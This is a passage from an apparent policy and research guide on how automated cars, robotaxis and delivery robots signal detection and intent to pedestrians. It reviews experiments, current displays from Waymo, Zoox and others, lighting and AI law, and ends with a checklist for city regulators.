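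| Signal | Hits | False alarms | Judgement (d′) | Caution (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 11% | 0.42 | 1.02 |
| Pulsing band | 21% | 7% | 0.67 | 1.14 |
| Flashing headlights | 34% | 17% | 0.54 | 0.68 |

With the headlights, caution fell by a third while judgement hardly changed, so counting only hits would make the headlights look like a success. Judgement hardly changed because both signals came on whenever the car braked, and so couldn't help anyone tell the two cases apart. The differences in d′ are probably due to chance or practice. The calculation is rough, since it pools everyone's crossings and leaves out people who set off at once.

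Because a false alarm can kill, it is safer to first set a limit on false alarms and then pick the signal with the most hits among those that stay below it. That signal may not be the one with the highest d′.

### Make the signal wrong

Researchers can test whether people still check a signal against the car's movement by showing them a false signal after a series of true ones. Kaleefathullah and colleagues did this with a yielding signal, and people followed the false one into the road.

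Sixty people aged 18 to 35 each crossed a single virtual lane 50 times in a University of Leeds simulator, a room where they could walk around and see their own bodies. The car came round a blind corner at 30 miles an hour, and a thick white band of light pulsed to signal that it would yield. In the first 36 encounters, the band lit up 18 times, and the car yielded each time.

In the 37th encounter, the band lit up when the car was 38 metres away, but the car kept its speed. It reached the participant 2.8 seconds later, slightly less than the time needed to walk across the lane. After 12 more ordinary encounters, the researchers repeated the false signal in the 50th. The table shows how many people were on the road when the car passed.

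| | Light had come on 1 s before braking | Light had come on 1 s after braking began |
|---|---|---|
| First false signal | 10 of 28 | 9 of 25 |
| Second false signal | 0 of 28 | 5 of 25 |

These participants almost never stepped into the road when the car drove on with its light band off, so the false signal itself caused about a third of them to step out. The car hit some of them, who were more than a metre into the lane when it came through.

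Kaleefathullah and colleagues had expected the early light to be more dangerous, because it rewards people for walking before they can see any braking. But at the first false signal, both groups walked out equally often, even though the car wasn't slowing and the other group had only ever seen the band light up on a car that already was.

At the second false signal, people used to the early light did better than those used to the late one. The researchers suggest that they had learned from the first false signal to wait a moment and see whether the vehicle braked. A late light leaves people less time to learn this. This explanation is a guess made after the fact, but it weakens the case for choosing a late light on safety grounds alone.

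Trust fell to about 2 out of 10 after each false signal. It recovered as soon as the band was correct again, although people with the early light remained somewhat warier than before. A company that asked about trust a few encounters after a failure might not notice the drop.

Two choices affect how well the result applies to real streets. The researchers brightened the band after people overlooked it in pilot tests, so the finding applies to signals that people notice. They also excluded seven participants who had been on the road, or already across it, in more than six of the 18 encounters in which the car didn't yield. This isolates the effect of the signal, but the result doesn't account for reckless pedestrians.

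An earlier experiment seems to contradict these results. Holländer, Wintersberger and Butz (2019), in *Overtrust in External Cues of Automated Vehicles*, had 18 people approach a virtual road 12 times. A car came towards them at 30 km/h and displayed a green figure if it was going to stop or a yellow hand if it wasn't. For nine of the participants, the display was wrong in the ninth trial, and none of the nine crossed.

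But this experiment was too small to contradict the later one in Leeds. The error alternated between two kinds, so only four or five people saw the dangerous kind, a green figure on a car that kept going. If each of five people had a 36% chance of walking out, as in Leeds, there would still be an 11% chance that none of them would.

The remaining participants saw a yellow hand on a car that came to a complete stop. They still waited, and said the hand was the reason. A display can therefore outweigh a car's movement, though here it only delayed people.

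Holländer and colleagues infer a risk of overtrust mostly from the ratings. Trust in the display started high, dropped in the ninth trial and recovered in the tenth. These ratings are weak evidence of overtrust, because a person whose trust recovers after one error in 12 trials may still check the car next time. Comparing the groups doesn't help either, because the two groups of nine probably differed for reasons other than the error. Over all 12 trials, people who had seen the error gave higher average safety ratings than the others (4.31 out of 5 against 3.88).

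In a questionnaire at the end of the experiment, 16 of the 18 participants answered that the car had behaved as expected. They must include at least seven of the nine who had seen the display contradict what the car did. Researchers who want to know whether people noticed an error should therefore ask straight after it happens.

### Decide how many encounters are enough

If a company shows a false signal to 30 people and nobody steps out, the true rate of unsafe crossings could still be as high as about 10%, by the usual 95% standard. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no unsafe crossings in n independent encounters is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest plausible rate, which is close to 3 divided by n.

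| Encounters without an unsafe crossing | Highest plausible true rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | About 10% |
| 300 | About 1% |
| 3,000 | About 0.1% |

The encounters must be independent, and ten trials with one person aren't. In the experiment by Lee and colleagues, five people accounted for all 11 collisions with flashing headlights. If 30 people do ten trials each, the effective number of trials is:

300 / (1 + 9r)

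Here r ranges from 0, when one person's trials are no more alike than trials from different people, to 1, when each person always does the same thing. If r is 0.3, the 300 trials provide about as much information as 81 independent trials, and the highest plausible rate rises from 1% to nearly 4%.

False signals are even harder to test. Each person can have only one first encounter with a false signal, so the company needs 300 people to get 300 first encounters.

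It also has to combine this result with the signal's own error rate. If a yielding signal is false once in every 2,000 times it lights up, and 36% of people walk out when it is false, then someone steps in front of a car that isn't stopping in about 180 of every million encounters where the signal lights up. Researchers can measure the 36% in a simulator by making the signal fail on purpose, but they can get the signal's error rate only from records of real driving.

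### Find out what people believe about the car

People's behavior in front of an automated car may reflect their opinion of such cars as much as anything the car shows them. Gill, Bigazzi and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomy bias*, measured this opinion by showing 1,133 people in British Columbia eight short clips of pedestrians and cars at crosswalks without signals. All the cars had human drivers, but the researchers described four of each person's clips, chosen at random, as showing self-driving vehicles. Participants rated whether the car had yielded properly and how safe and comfortable the pedestrian was.

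Only eight people wrote comments that showed they suspected the deception before the researchers revealed it. On average, the self-driving label lowered all three ratings slightly. The researchers compared this effect with that of passing time (the gap between one party leaving the point where their paths cross and the other arriving there). For the average person to consider the pedestrian equally comfortable, a car with the self-driving label would need to leave 0.4 seconds more.

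Opinions varied widely around that average. Gill and colleagues treated a difference of at least one second as meaningful and classed 41% of people as sceptics and 34% as optimists about self-driving cars. They calculate that if a self-driving car left 3.7 seconds more than a human driver, 85% of people would be as comfortable with it. That figure is probably too high, because each person rated only eight clips and the noise in the individual estimates makes opinions look more varied than they are. Only 13.5% of the individual comfort estimates differed significantly from zero.

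Participants also rated other people's crossings from a screen, so the study doesn't show that anyone would wait 0.4 seconds longer, but it shows that a label alone can shift ratings. If a trial compares an "automated car with a light" with an "ordinary car without one", researchers can't separate the effect of the light from that of the label. They should ensure that participants believe the same thing about the car in every condition, and ask them afterwards what they believed.

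In *Pedestrians' perceived vulnerability and observed behaviours relating to crossing and passing interactions*, Hulse (2022) asked 267 people who lived or worked in Greenwich, London, to rate the risk of becoming a casualty. They rated the risk to pedestrians about the same with driverless vehicles as with human drivers, and thought only passengers would be in more danger with driverless vehicles.

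### Repeat over days, then move to the street

The Leeds experiment lasted about an hour, and the one by Holländer and colleagues about 45 minutes. Neither can show what people do after weeks of correct signals, when they may have stopped checking. A company should bring the same people back on several days and save the first false signal for a later visit. Some participants should return a week later to show whether any new caution lasts.

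Tests have to start in a simulator, because nobody can safely stage a false yielding signal in front of a real moving car. But simulators can make people more or less cautious than they would be on a real road. Some of Holländer and colleagues' participants were afraid of walking into the wall of the real room. In Leeds, the seven excluded participants had walked in front of moving cars in a way the researchers considered unrealistic.

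The next step is to test the signal on a real car on a closed road. Participants can step back from the kerb to show when they would no longer cross, as in the Delft experiment. The test shows whether they can see the signal in daylight and whether they still prefer it to the car's movement.

On the street, researchers with good records can measure how often the signal is wrong when no one has staged the error, and count people who hesitate, turn back or give up. *eHMI* (2021), a review of external interfaces, describes a street trial of a car with a fake lidar in which every pedestrian crossed without hesitating. The car had no sensors to take measurements, so the researchers worked from video, and they ran every test just after a roundabout. Such a trial shows little more than that people will cross in front of the car at that spot.

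The newest field results come from an automated shuttle that researchers from two universities tested on a campus in Chemnitz, Germany, in July and August 2026. In one study, the shuttle approached people at different speeds while appearing to drive itself, to have a human driver or to be under remote control. Who appeared to be driving made no significant difference to how people experienced the encounter, according to idw's *How Should Automated Vehicles Interact with Pedestrians?* (2026), a press release on a German science news service. People felt slightly less safe and comfortable at higher speeds. In the other study, how the shuttle braked and where it stopped had a substantial effect.

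These results are preliminary, and the press release gives no sample sizes. They don't necessarily conflict with the deception experiment, because a small study could easily miss an average effect of 0.4 seconds. People standing in front of a real shuttle can also see it braking, and may care less about who or what is driving. If the full results confirm this, a company that can afford only one more round of tests should probably test braking.

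### When people know that the car will stop

People can also rely on a car in a way its makers didn't intend. If they are sure it will stop, they can step out in front of it whenever they like. According to Hulse, Millard-Ball predicted in 2018 that pedestrians would take more risks around automated vehicles because they would expect these vehicles to be more cautious and law-abiding than human drivers.

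The prediction is easiest to follow as a game of chicken, in which each side wants to go first but a collision is far worse than giving way. The numbers in this table are invented. The first in each pair is how bad the outcome is for the pedestrian, and the second is how bad it is for the car's side.

| | The car yields | The car drives on |
|---|---|---|
| She walks | 0, 1 | 1,000, 100 |
| She waits | 2, 2 | 1, 0 |

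She does best by walking if she expects the car to yield and by waiting if she expects it to drive on. If the chance that the car drives on is p, her expected loss is 1,000p from walking and 2 − p from waiting, so walking is better only if p is below about one in 500. With human drivers, who may be distracted or refuse to stop, p is usually higher than that, so she waits. With a car that she knows will stop for anyone in its path, p is close to zero and she can always go first.

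For her, p also includes the chance that the car hasn't detected her or can't brake in time. A lamp that signals detection removes some of this doubt. This helps cautious people cross, but bold people can also use the lamp to judge when it is safe to get in the car's way.

People's behaviour around real driverless pods only partly fits the prediction. In 2018, Hulse and a colleague watched pedestrians in a shared space in Greenwich, where pods drove at about 9 miles an hour with a steward on board. When a pod came towards people head-on, 95% moved aside for it, and 73% did so when it came up behind them. People in groups gave way less often than people on their own. Of the 66 pedestrians who crossed a pod's path, 89% didn't wait for it to pass, although almost half of those went behind it.

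Hulse concludes that the observations don't support the prediction. The passing encounters fit her conclusion, but the crossings are weaker evidence for it. In the studies of human-driven traffic that she cites, only 60% to 65% of pedestrians didn't wait. Of those who crossed in front of a pod in Greenwich, 53% did so when it was within 10 metres, a distance it would cover in 2.4 seconds. But the pods were slow, and she had no human-driven vehicles at the same spot for comparison, so people may have been bold because of the low speed rather than the lack of a driver. Hulse also warns that pedestrians may take more risks as they get used to such vehicles.

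One man in Greenwich deliberately stayed in front of a pod that was trying to pass, making it crawl along behind him before he swore at it and let it through. Carscoops' *PSA* (2026), a car news article, describes a similar case with the Cybercab, Tesla's robotaxi without a steering wheel or pedals. In a clip from September, a man hid behind a pole and jumped into the street in front of one. The car stopped, and when he ran alongside it and tried again, it stopped every time. A Jeep driver stuck behind it had to change lanes. A single clip can't show how common this is, or whether the next car would detect someone who jumps out from behind a pole.

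Whether such people have regained control depends on who had it before. On a street where human drivers rarely give way, pedestrians wait because drivers could hurt them, and a car that reliably stops gives them back some of the control they lost to traffic. The man in front of the Cybercab wasn't trying to get anywhere, and he took control from the driver behind and from anyone inside the car, who could neither steer round him nor drive away. A car that anybody can stop is dangerous for a passenger who is being threatened.

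The gain also goes mainly to people who are quick and bold. Someone in a wheelchair, or someone who can't see the car, is unlikely to move into the road to find out whether it will brake. They benefit only if the car also yields to people who wait at the kerb.

A company might want to make its cars less predictable, and Hulse argues that cars which always yield would be too slow to be useful. But with the invented numbers, a car would have to hit people more than once in every 500 times they walked out before walking out stopped being worth the risk. The car doesn't have to stop for everyone standing on the pavement, but it has to stop for anyone already in its path whenever it can. The police would deal with deliberate obstruction, as they already do when people block human drivers.

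Street tests should run long enough to show whether more people start stepping out without looking, and whether those who wait at the kerb still get a chance to cross.

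## Check what the rules require and what machines in service show

Anyone judging a robotaxi service can start by noting what its cars show people outside. In 2018, the industry had no standard for signalling a car's intentions, and Waymo's cars had no special signals, according to Axios' *AV rollouts advancing, but their signals remain a work in progress* (2018). Companies have since added lights, icons and recorded voices, though most of these have little to do with whether the car has perceived anyone.

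### Waymo's roof display

Waymo's display began as a way for passengers to find their car. In April 2021, according to Waymo (2021), a passenger could choose two letters that appeared on a dashboard screen, visible through the windscreen. The letters later moved to the roof, where the housing of the laser scanner contains LEDs that people can see from all sides. (Tran and colleagues date the roof letters to 2020, but the company's own 2021 post still puts them on the dashboard.)

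Messages for other people came next. Waymo's *Keeping riders and other road users safe with Safe Exit features* (2023) introduced icons of a person getting in or out, to warn cyclists and others that a door might open. It cites San Francisco's transport agency, which ranks cyclists hitting an opening door as the second most common collision causing injury or death. TechSpot's *Waymo driverless cars will introduce new visual cues to state their intentions* describes two more symbols, one for yielding and one for a person crossing.

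The roof can now show at least six things:

| Display | Who can use it | Kind of message |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo's logo | Anyone nearby | Identifies the company |
| Passenger's initials | The passenger | None for other people |
| Boarding icon, facing backwards | Drivers and cyclists behind | Why the car has stopped |
| Exit icon, on all four sides | Anyone about to pass the car | A door may open |
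| Yellow pedestrian symbol | People who can't see who is crossing | Detection, passed on to others |
| Yielding icon (at first, moving grey and white rectangles) | The pedestrian in front | Intent |

The yellow symbol would have helped Chloe, the cyclist in the earlier example, who couldn't tell why the car ahead of her had stopped.

The yielding icon matters most to someone waiting to cross. Ryan Powell, Waymo's head of user experience, explains its origin in a talk that the Institute of Design published as *Designing for Trust in Urban Systems with Ryan Powell of Waymo* (2025). His team asked pedestrians in San Francisco when they felt unsure about a Waymo. They mostly had trouble when the car had stopped or was stopping, because its movement no longer showed what it would do. They stood at the corner wondering whether it had seen them and whether to walk. This agrees with the experiments,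 in which signals helped most with stationary cars.

According to Powell, the icon appears when a Waymo is already waiting at a stop sign, and it means that the car sees the pedestrian and that it is okay for her to cross. Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), a filing with the California Public Utilities Commission, refers to a pedestrian yielding icon. Waymo therefore seems to have described the same icon as a detection message, an instruction and an intent message.

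The difference matters because someone who reads the icon as an instruction may not look for traffic in the next lane. Powell says that choosing what should trigger the signal took a lot of fine-tuning, but he doesn't say what the trigger is. He adds, without giving figures, that Waymo studies street recordings to see how the icon affects people, and that its work on the problem is still at an early stage.

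Powell describes the icon's use at stop signs and says it isn't used at traffic lights. A pedestrian can't expect to see it at every crossing, so she can't take its absence as a sign that the car hasn't detected her.

Waymo's cars also edge forward at four-way stops to show they are about to take their turn. A pedestrian there has to work out whether a car is waiting for her or about to go, and the icon may be the clearest way to tell.

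### What passengers see and pedestrians don't

Waymo gives its passengers much more information about what the car has perceived. A screen in the cabin shows nearby vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians. It highlights a crosswalk when the car is yielding to someone there, and it can display a message that the car is yielding to a cyclist. Caron Whitaker of the League of American Bicyclists, whom Waymo quotes, noticed that the screen showed cyclists she couldn't see from her seat, but those cyclists had no way of knowing they were on it.

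The car therefore already has the information that a detection message needs, and Waymo shows it to passengers but not to the people around the car. The history of the passenger screen is a reason for caution about putting the same picture on the outside. The first version drew other vehicles from laser points, which covered only the surfaces facing the car. Passengers thought the car couldn't see well, so the designers replaced the points with solid shapes. Later they added traffic cones to the display, and passengers trusted the car more.

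Powell says openly that the screen is meant to build trust, and the solid shapes may well show what the software has detected more accurately than the ragged points did. But a pedestrian needs a display that makes her distrust the car when it has missed her. A company that adjusts a display until people feel confident may remove the gaps that would have warned them.

When something interrupts a trip, Waymo's staff can also play recorded messages through the car's outside speakers, such as "I'm planning to move but need more space", and the car can play some messages by itself. These are intent messages, and one like this might have ended the standstills in Sardinia, where people didn't know the shuttle was waiting for them to move.

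### Zoox, Tesla and the Chinese robotaxis

Amazon-owned Zoox runs a robotaxi that has no steering wheel, looks the same from both ends and can drive in either direction. Zoox's *Law Enforcement Interaction Plan* (2025) explains the vehicle's lights to police and emergency crews. Small indicators near the ends glow green when the vehicle is driving itself, and are orange, purple or unlit when it isn't. A firefighter can use them to judge whether the vehicle might drive off, but a pedestrian who hasn't read the plan could take green to mean that she may go.

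She is more likely to want to know which way the vehicle will move. Reflectors distinguish the front from the rear, and Zoox moved them in June 2026 to make them easier to see, according to The Next Web's *Zoox redesigns its robotaxi interior ahead of commercial launch* (2026). Engadget's *Amazon Zoox's latest robotaxi looks (marginally) less like a toy car* adds that they change colour. The vehicle indicates its next move with ordinary turn signals and brake lights, which Amazon presents as a way to communicate with other drivers.

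Zoox's remote operators can also play recorded messages. One warns that the vehicle is about to move, and another tells people that it won't move and that they can approach. The second is an unusually strong promise, and people can rely on it only if the operator controls the vehicle. An operator has to be watching to play either message, so the messages can't help in an ordinary crossing that lasts a few seconds. They are more useful after a crash, when bystanders most need the vehicle to stay still.

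People outside can also speak to an operator through the door. Axios' *Seeking a common language for self-driving cars* (2021) reports that Zoox was testing 32 speakers that could aim sound at particular people. The article also describes a light pattern that came closer to signalling detection alone. Ford and the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute developed it to follow another road user's movement and show that the car had recognised them.

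Tesla's Cybercab gives passengers a Stop button between the cabin lights and a Pull Over option on the screen, according to Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride*. A pedestrian can't reach either control, but she can watch how the car moves. A city should ask Tesla what else, if anything, she is supposed to look for.

Baidu and Pony.ai, two of the main robotaxi companies in China, rely mostly on their cars' movement to communicate with people nearby. Tran and colleagues found no public record of a widely used external interface on these cars, but they warn that documents about Chinese services are sparse and that they searched only English publications. WeRide, another Chinese company, uses an ordinary horn, in keeping with local habits. A horn gets people's attention but doesn't tell them whether the car will stop.

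### Mercedes-Benz's turquoise lamps

Mercedes-Benz has approval for turquoise lamps that show when a car is driving itself, though not whether it has perceived anyone. Unlike an empty robotaxi, a Level 3 car has a person in the driver's seat, who may be reading or watching a film. If that person looks up, a pedestrian could think she has made eye contact with the driver. When the lamps are lit, she can tell that the person isn't controlling the car, so a glance from them doesn't show whether it will stop.

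The lamp can also help a police officer who sees someone at the wheel with a phone. It keeps the pedestrian from relying on a cue that would have misled her, but it doesn't give her a better one.

### Delivery robots on the pavement

Delivery robots share the pavement with people who may have nowhere else to walk. Tran and colleagues found four kinds of delivery robot in service that use external signals. Coco's robots use lights, flags and operating sounds so that people notice them. Kiwibot and Serve Robotics give their robots eyes or other expressive features that make them seem friendlier and give people some idea of what they will do.

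A flag helps people notice a robot, especially those with poor sight, but it shows only that the robot is there. A robot's eyes can show that it has detected someone if they follow that person. If they follow the robot's route, they show where it intends to go, and if they only blink and smile, they show neither. A photograph won't reveal which of these the eyes do, so a city should ask what controls their movement.

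Some companies have considered using these surfaces for advertising or entertainment. Kiwibot explored turning its robots into mobile billboards after it bought an advertising business, and Ottobots proposed several screens for entertaining customers. An advertisement competes for attention with any safety message next to it, and people who learn to ignore one will probably ignore the other too.

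Pavements have no lanes and usually no rule about who passes on which side. At walking speed, a robot's early stop communicates most of what a message could. But stopping isn't enough for a wheelchair user who can't move aside on a narrow pavement, because the robot still blocks her way. She needs to know that it has perceived her and will back up or move over.

### What vehicle law and technical standards require

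Vehicle law already requires some intent messages, such as turn signals and brake lights, which show what a car will do or is doing. Tran and colleagues report that Waymo added legally required reversing beeps in 2025. Rules on automated driving mostly concern status, and older lighting rules restrict what a company may add.

| Rule or standard | Standing | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| SAE J3134 | Voluntary practice, 2019 | A cyan lamp that stays on while the car drives itself: status |
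| ISO/PAS 23735 | Published guidance, 2025 | Design of visual messages from automated vehicles |
| Singapore's rules for autonomous vehicles | In force for trials, 2024 | Distinctive lighting for automated mode: status |
| Chinese standard for marker lamps | Draft, 2023 | Lamps for automated mode: status |
| ISO 4448 series | Drafts since 2022 | Delivery and service robots on pavements |
| US standard FMVSS 108 | Binding | Colour, position and operation of vehicle lamps |
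| UN Regulation 48 | Binding in many countries | Which lamps a vehicle may carry |
| UN Regulation 149 | Binding in many countries | Symbols projected on the road must be white |

Tran and colleagues assembled most of this list from the research literature, and they describe no duty to tell a person that the vehicle has perceived her. They write in one place that Singapore's rules require distinctive lighting, and in another that the rules allow the authorities to require external signals. Either way, the lighting they mention concerns automated mode. The Chinese document is a recommended standard, so even a final version wouldn't bind companies unless another rule made it compulsory.

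The lighting rules would also affect a company that fitted a detection lamp voluntarily. Wilbrink and colleagues explain that FMVSS 108 allows white or amber light at the front and keeps new lamps away from existing ones, so that people don't confuse them. The cyan of J3134 is neither, so a carmaker that follows this voluntary practice has to get regulators to accept the colour. UN Regulation 48 was stricter when they wrote in 2023, because it didn't permit any additional systems for visual communication. A roof display like Waymo's would probably have needed an exemption in countries that apply the regulation.

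A UN task force has worked on signals for automated vehicles since 2019. Separately, the UN forum that writes vehicle regulations set June 2026 as its target for adopting a regulation on automated driving systems. The drafts rely on tests, monitoring in service, and a safety case, in which the manufacturer uses evidence to argue that the vehicle is safe. This leaves the choice of signals largely to the manufacturer, but an authority reviewing a safety case can ask how people outside the vehicle are supposed to know what it will do.

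In the United States, NHTSA announced in July 2026 that it was speeding up work on the first federal performance standards for automated vehicles, according to Streetsblog. Earlier that month, the agency had warned about a pattern of driverless vehicles interfering with police and other emergency workers. The standards aren't binding yet, but a city that wants them to cover the information vehicles give pedestrians can argue for that now.

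Vehicles can also operate under exemptions. Zoox's *Rider Manual* (2025) describes its robotaxi as a demonstration vehicle exempt from applicable US safety standards. In June 2026, Zoox was still waiting for a commercial exemption that would cover up to 2,500 vehicles. Regulators have a good opportunity to set conditions when granting an exemption, since the company needs their permission and the fleet is still small.

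### Why status lamps came first

A status lamp is much easier to regulate than a detection lamp. It shows only whether the automated system is on, so an inspector can check it in a garage. To check a detection lamp, the inspector would need many encounters with different people, an independent record of who was there, and agreed limits on how often the lamp may light wrongly or fail to light. A status lamp also looks the same to everyone, so nobody has to work out whom it is for.

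Companies have their own reasons to prefer a lamp that shows only that the car is driving itself. It gives people no assurance about how the car will respond to them. If a car hit someone while its detection lamp was lit, the company would have to explain why in court.

The research has had a similar emphasis. Wilbrink and colleagues devote one principle to identifying the automation level and another to communicating intent, but none to detection. They mention detection under side effects, where they recommend a directed signal that shows which people the vehicle has detected and is addressing, so that others don't think the signal is meant for them.

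There is a reasonable case for this order. Intent messages have better experimental support than detection messages, and a lamp that shows only that the software is on is unlikely to mislead anyone about a particular crossing. But regulators shouldn't treat a status lamp as a first step toward showing detection, since it doesn't show whether the car has perceived anyone. It could still help if a rule required every car with a turquoise marker to have a detection lamp too, because people who saw the marker would know to look for the other lamp.

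### Rights to notice, access and explanation

European law gives people some rights over automated systems that affect them, regardless of what lamps the machine has. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies when a company handles information about an identifiable person, and video of someone on a street corner can easily qualify. Articles 13 and 14 entitle them to learn who is collecting the data and why. Under Article 15 they can ask for a copy. The company normally has one month to answer, plus two more if the request is complex.

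This kind of notice is hard to give on the street. The usual solution is a short sign on the car with a link to the details, though few people read the side of a moving car. One of Zoox's recorded messages tells people that the vehicle is recording them, but Zoox wrote it for people who are misbehaving and need to keep away.

The EU's AI Act contains duties that sound closer to what a pedestrian needs. Three articles matter here:

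| Article | What it gives people | Which systems it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 26(11) | Notice that a high-risk system is making or supporting decisions about them | Uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring |
| 50(1) | Notice that they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious | Systems meant to interact directly with people |
| 86 | An explanation of the system's role in a decision that significantly affects them | Most uses listed in Annex III |

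None of these articles gives a pedestrian a right against a type-approved car's driving software, because Article 2(2) of the Act leaves such vehicles largely to their own legislation. When the European Commission writes new vehicle rules, it must take into account the Act's technical requirements for high-risk systems, including record-keeping and human oversight. The rights in Articles 26, 50 and 86 are not among those requirements, so new vehicle rules won't automatically include them.

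Although a delivery robot isn't a type-approved car, Annex III doesn't list steering along a pavement. Article 50 might apply to a robot that talks to people, but it would at most require the company to tell them that the robot is an AI system, which is another status message. Annex III does list safety components used in managing road traffic, which might cover software that controls traffic lights, but Article 86 excludes that category from the right to an explanation.

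An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force in July 2026 and postponed the duties for high-risk systems, including those in Article 26, to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Article 86 is in a different chapter, but it depends on the high-risk category, so it will probably have little effect before December 2027. The duty in Article 50(1) has applied since 2 August 2026.

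IEEE 7001, a voluntary 2021 standard on the transparency of autonomous systems, is one of the few documents that treat bystanders as a group with their own needs. It grades transparency from level 0 (none) to level 5, separately for users, for the general public and bystanders, and for experts such as safety certifiers, accident investigators and lawyers. A robotaxi whose passenger screen shows nearby cyclists could therefore score well for passengers and badly for the cyclists. The bystander levels mainly concern whether people can recognise the system as autonomous and learn what data it collects about them, so a high level wouldn't show that a pedestrian can tell in time whether a car will yield.

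### Why a right to be informed can't replace a cue

A pedestrian has to decide within seconds whether to cross, so even a perfect explanation four weeks later can't protect her from a car that failed to detect her. Someone refused a bank loan, by contrast, can wait a month for an answer and apply again.

General notice beforehand of how autonomous vehicles behave doesn't tell people whether a particular vehicle has detected them. Waymo, for example, designs its cars to leave at least three feet when they pass a cyclist. A cyclist who knows this has some reason to hold her course, but only if the car behind her has detected her.

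Notice and access are more useful for contesting what happened. Suppose a car drives past a wheelchair user at the same zebra crossing three mornings in a row. She can't tell whether the software took her for a street fixture, predicted that she would wait, or failed to detect her. These faults need different repairs, and only the car's records can show which one occurred. An injured person needs the same records to show that the product was defective.

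The right of access works worst for people the car didn't detect. If the software never detected someone, the company can truthfully report that she isn't in its list of tracked objects. She would appear only in the raw camera or laser recordings, if the company kept them. Under Article 11 of the GDPR, the company can also refuse her request if it shows that it can't identify her in its data, unless she provides details that allow it to. She should therefore send her request soon and include the exact time, the place, the car's number and a description of her clothes.

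### Records after an incident

Like the lamps, the records that the law requires mostly show the system's status. UN Regulation 157, which covers Level 3 lane-keeping systems, requires a device that records, among other things, when the system was switched on, when it asked the driver to take over and when it began an emergency manoeuvre. These records help to establish whether the human or the software was driving, but not whether the software had classified an object as a person.

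Germany's Road Traffic Act goes further on access by requiring the keeper of a car with an automated driving function to arrange, after a crash, for the stored data to reach a third party who needs them for a legal claim. The data record the position and time at which control passed between driver and system, or at which the system prompted the driver to take over or failed. They may not show whether the car perceived the injured person.

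The EU's new Product Liability Directive could fill part of this gap. It covers software and applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. If an injured person makes a plausible claim, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and if the manufacturer doesn't comply, the court must presume the product was defective. This eases the problem Burton and colleagues described, in which the victim has to prove a fault in software she can't inspect. The victim still has to go to court, and the manufacturer can disclose only what it has kept.

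Cruise's initial reports to NHTSA about the San Francisco crash in 2023 left out that the car had dragged the woman, and the company agreed in 2024 to pay a $1.5 million penalty. A victim has far less power than the regulator to discover such an omission, which is a good reason to require companies to preserve the recordings and give them to an independent body after any injury.

To make it possible to reconstruct an incident, the company must keep four records with synchronized timestamps: the raw sensor data, the software's list of objects with their classes and predicted paths, the car's plan, and the state of every signal the car shows to people outside. An investigator can then tell whether a yielding icon was lit by mistake or meant for somebody else. Nobody can check a witness's claim that the car signaled her to cross without the record of those signals.

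Companies also need a way for people outside the car to reach them. Waymo's passengers can call or chat with staff, who typically answer within 60 seconds. Anyone else can use a form on the website, and the company promises a first reply within 24 hours. That is reasonable for a complaint but too slow when a car is blocking a ramp. Zoox's door audio is a better model for that case, provided the operator answers and can do something about it.

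### A checklist for a city or regulator

A city may have no power over vehicle design, but it can put questions to the company and to whoever issues the permits. In California, any person or organisation can protest against a filing like Waymo's within 20 days. These questions cover what a reviewer should find out before supporting a deployment:

1. What does each light, icon and sound mean? The company should label every one as status, detection, intent or instruction, and say which step in the software triggers it.

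2. Where does the signal not appear? Ask for a list of situations, such as traffic lights, crossings without markings and car parks, in which a car can yield without showing anything.

3. Can people manage with the car's movement alone? Watch the cars brake for pedestrians with the display covered or switched off, because some people will never see it.

4. How often is the signal wrong? Ask for the rates of missed people, false lights and missing lights, with separate figures for the groups that software detects less reliably, and find out whether they rest on independent recordings.

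5. What happens when two people are waiting? Stage an encounter in which the car stops for one of them, and ask the other what the signal meant.

6. Who can't perceive the signal? Include blind, deaf and older people in the trial, and find out what the company offers them without a phone or special glasses.

7. Is the signal legal here? Check the colour and position against local lighting rules, and read the conditions of any exemption.

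8. Who hears about changes? A software update can alter what triggers an icon without altering how it looks. Waymo has to file a new safety plan in California if a change in its operations would materially affect the plan. A permit could apply the same condition to every outside signal.

9. Who can keep a stopped car from moving? Call the emergency number from the pavement and time the answer. Ask which actions remote staff can authorise and whether the company logs them.

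10. What does the company record, and who can get it? Require it to preserve the four kinds of record after any injury, and after any complaint that reaches it in time. Set a deadline for giving the injured person a readable account of what the car perceived.

11. Can a pavement robot get out of the way? Send a wheelchair user and someone with a long cane towards it at the narrowest point on its route.
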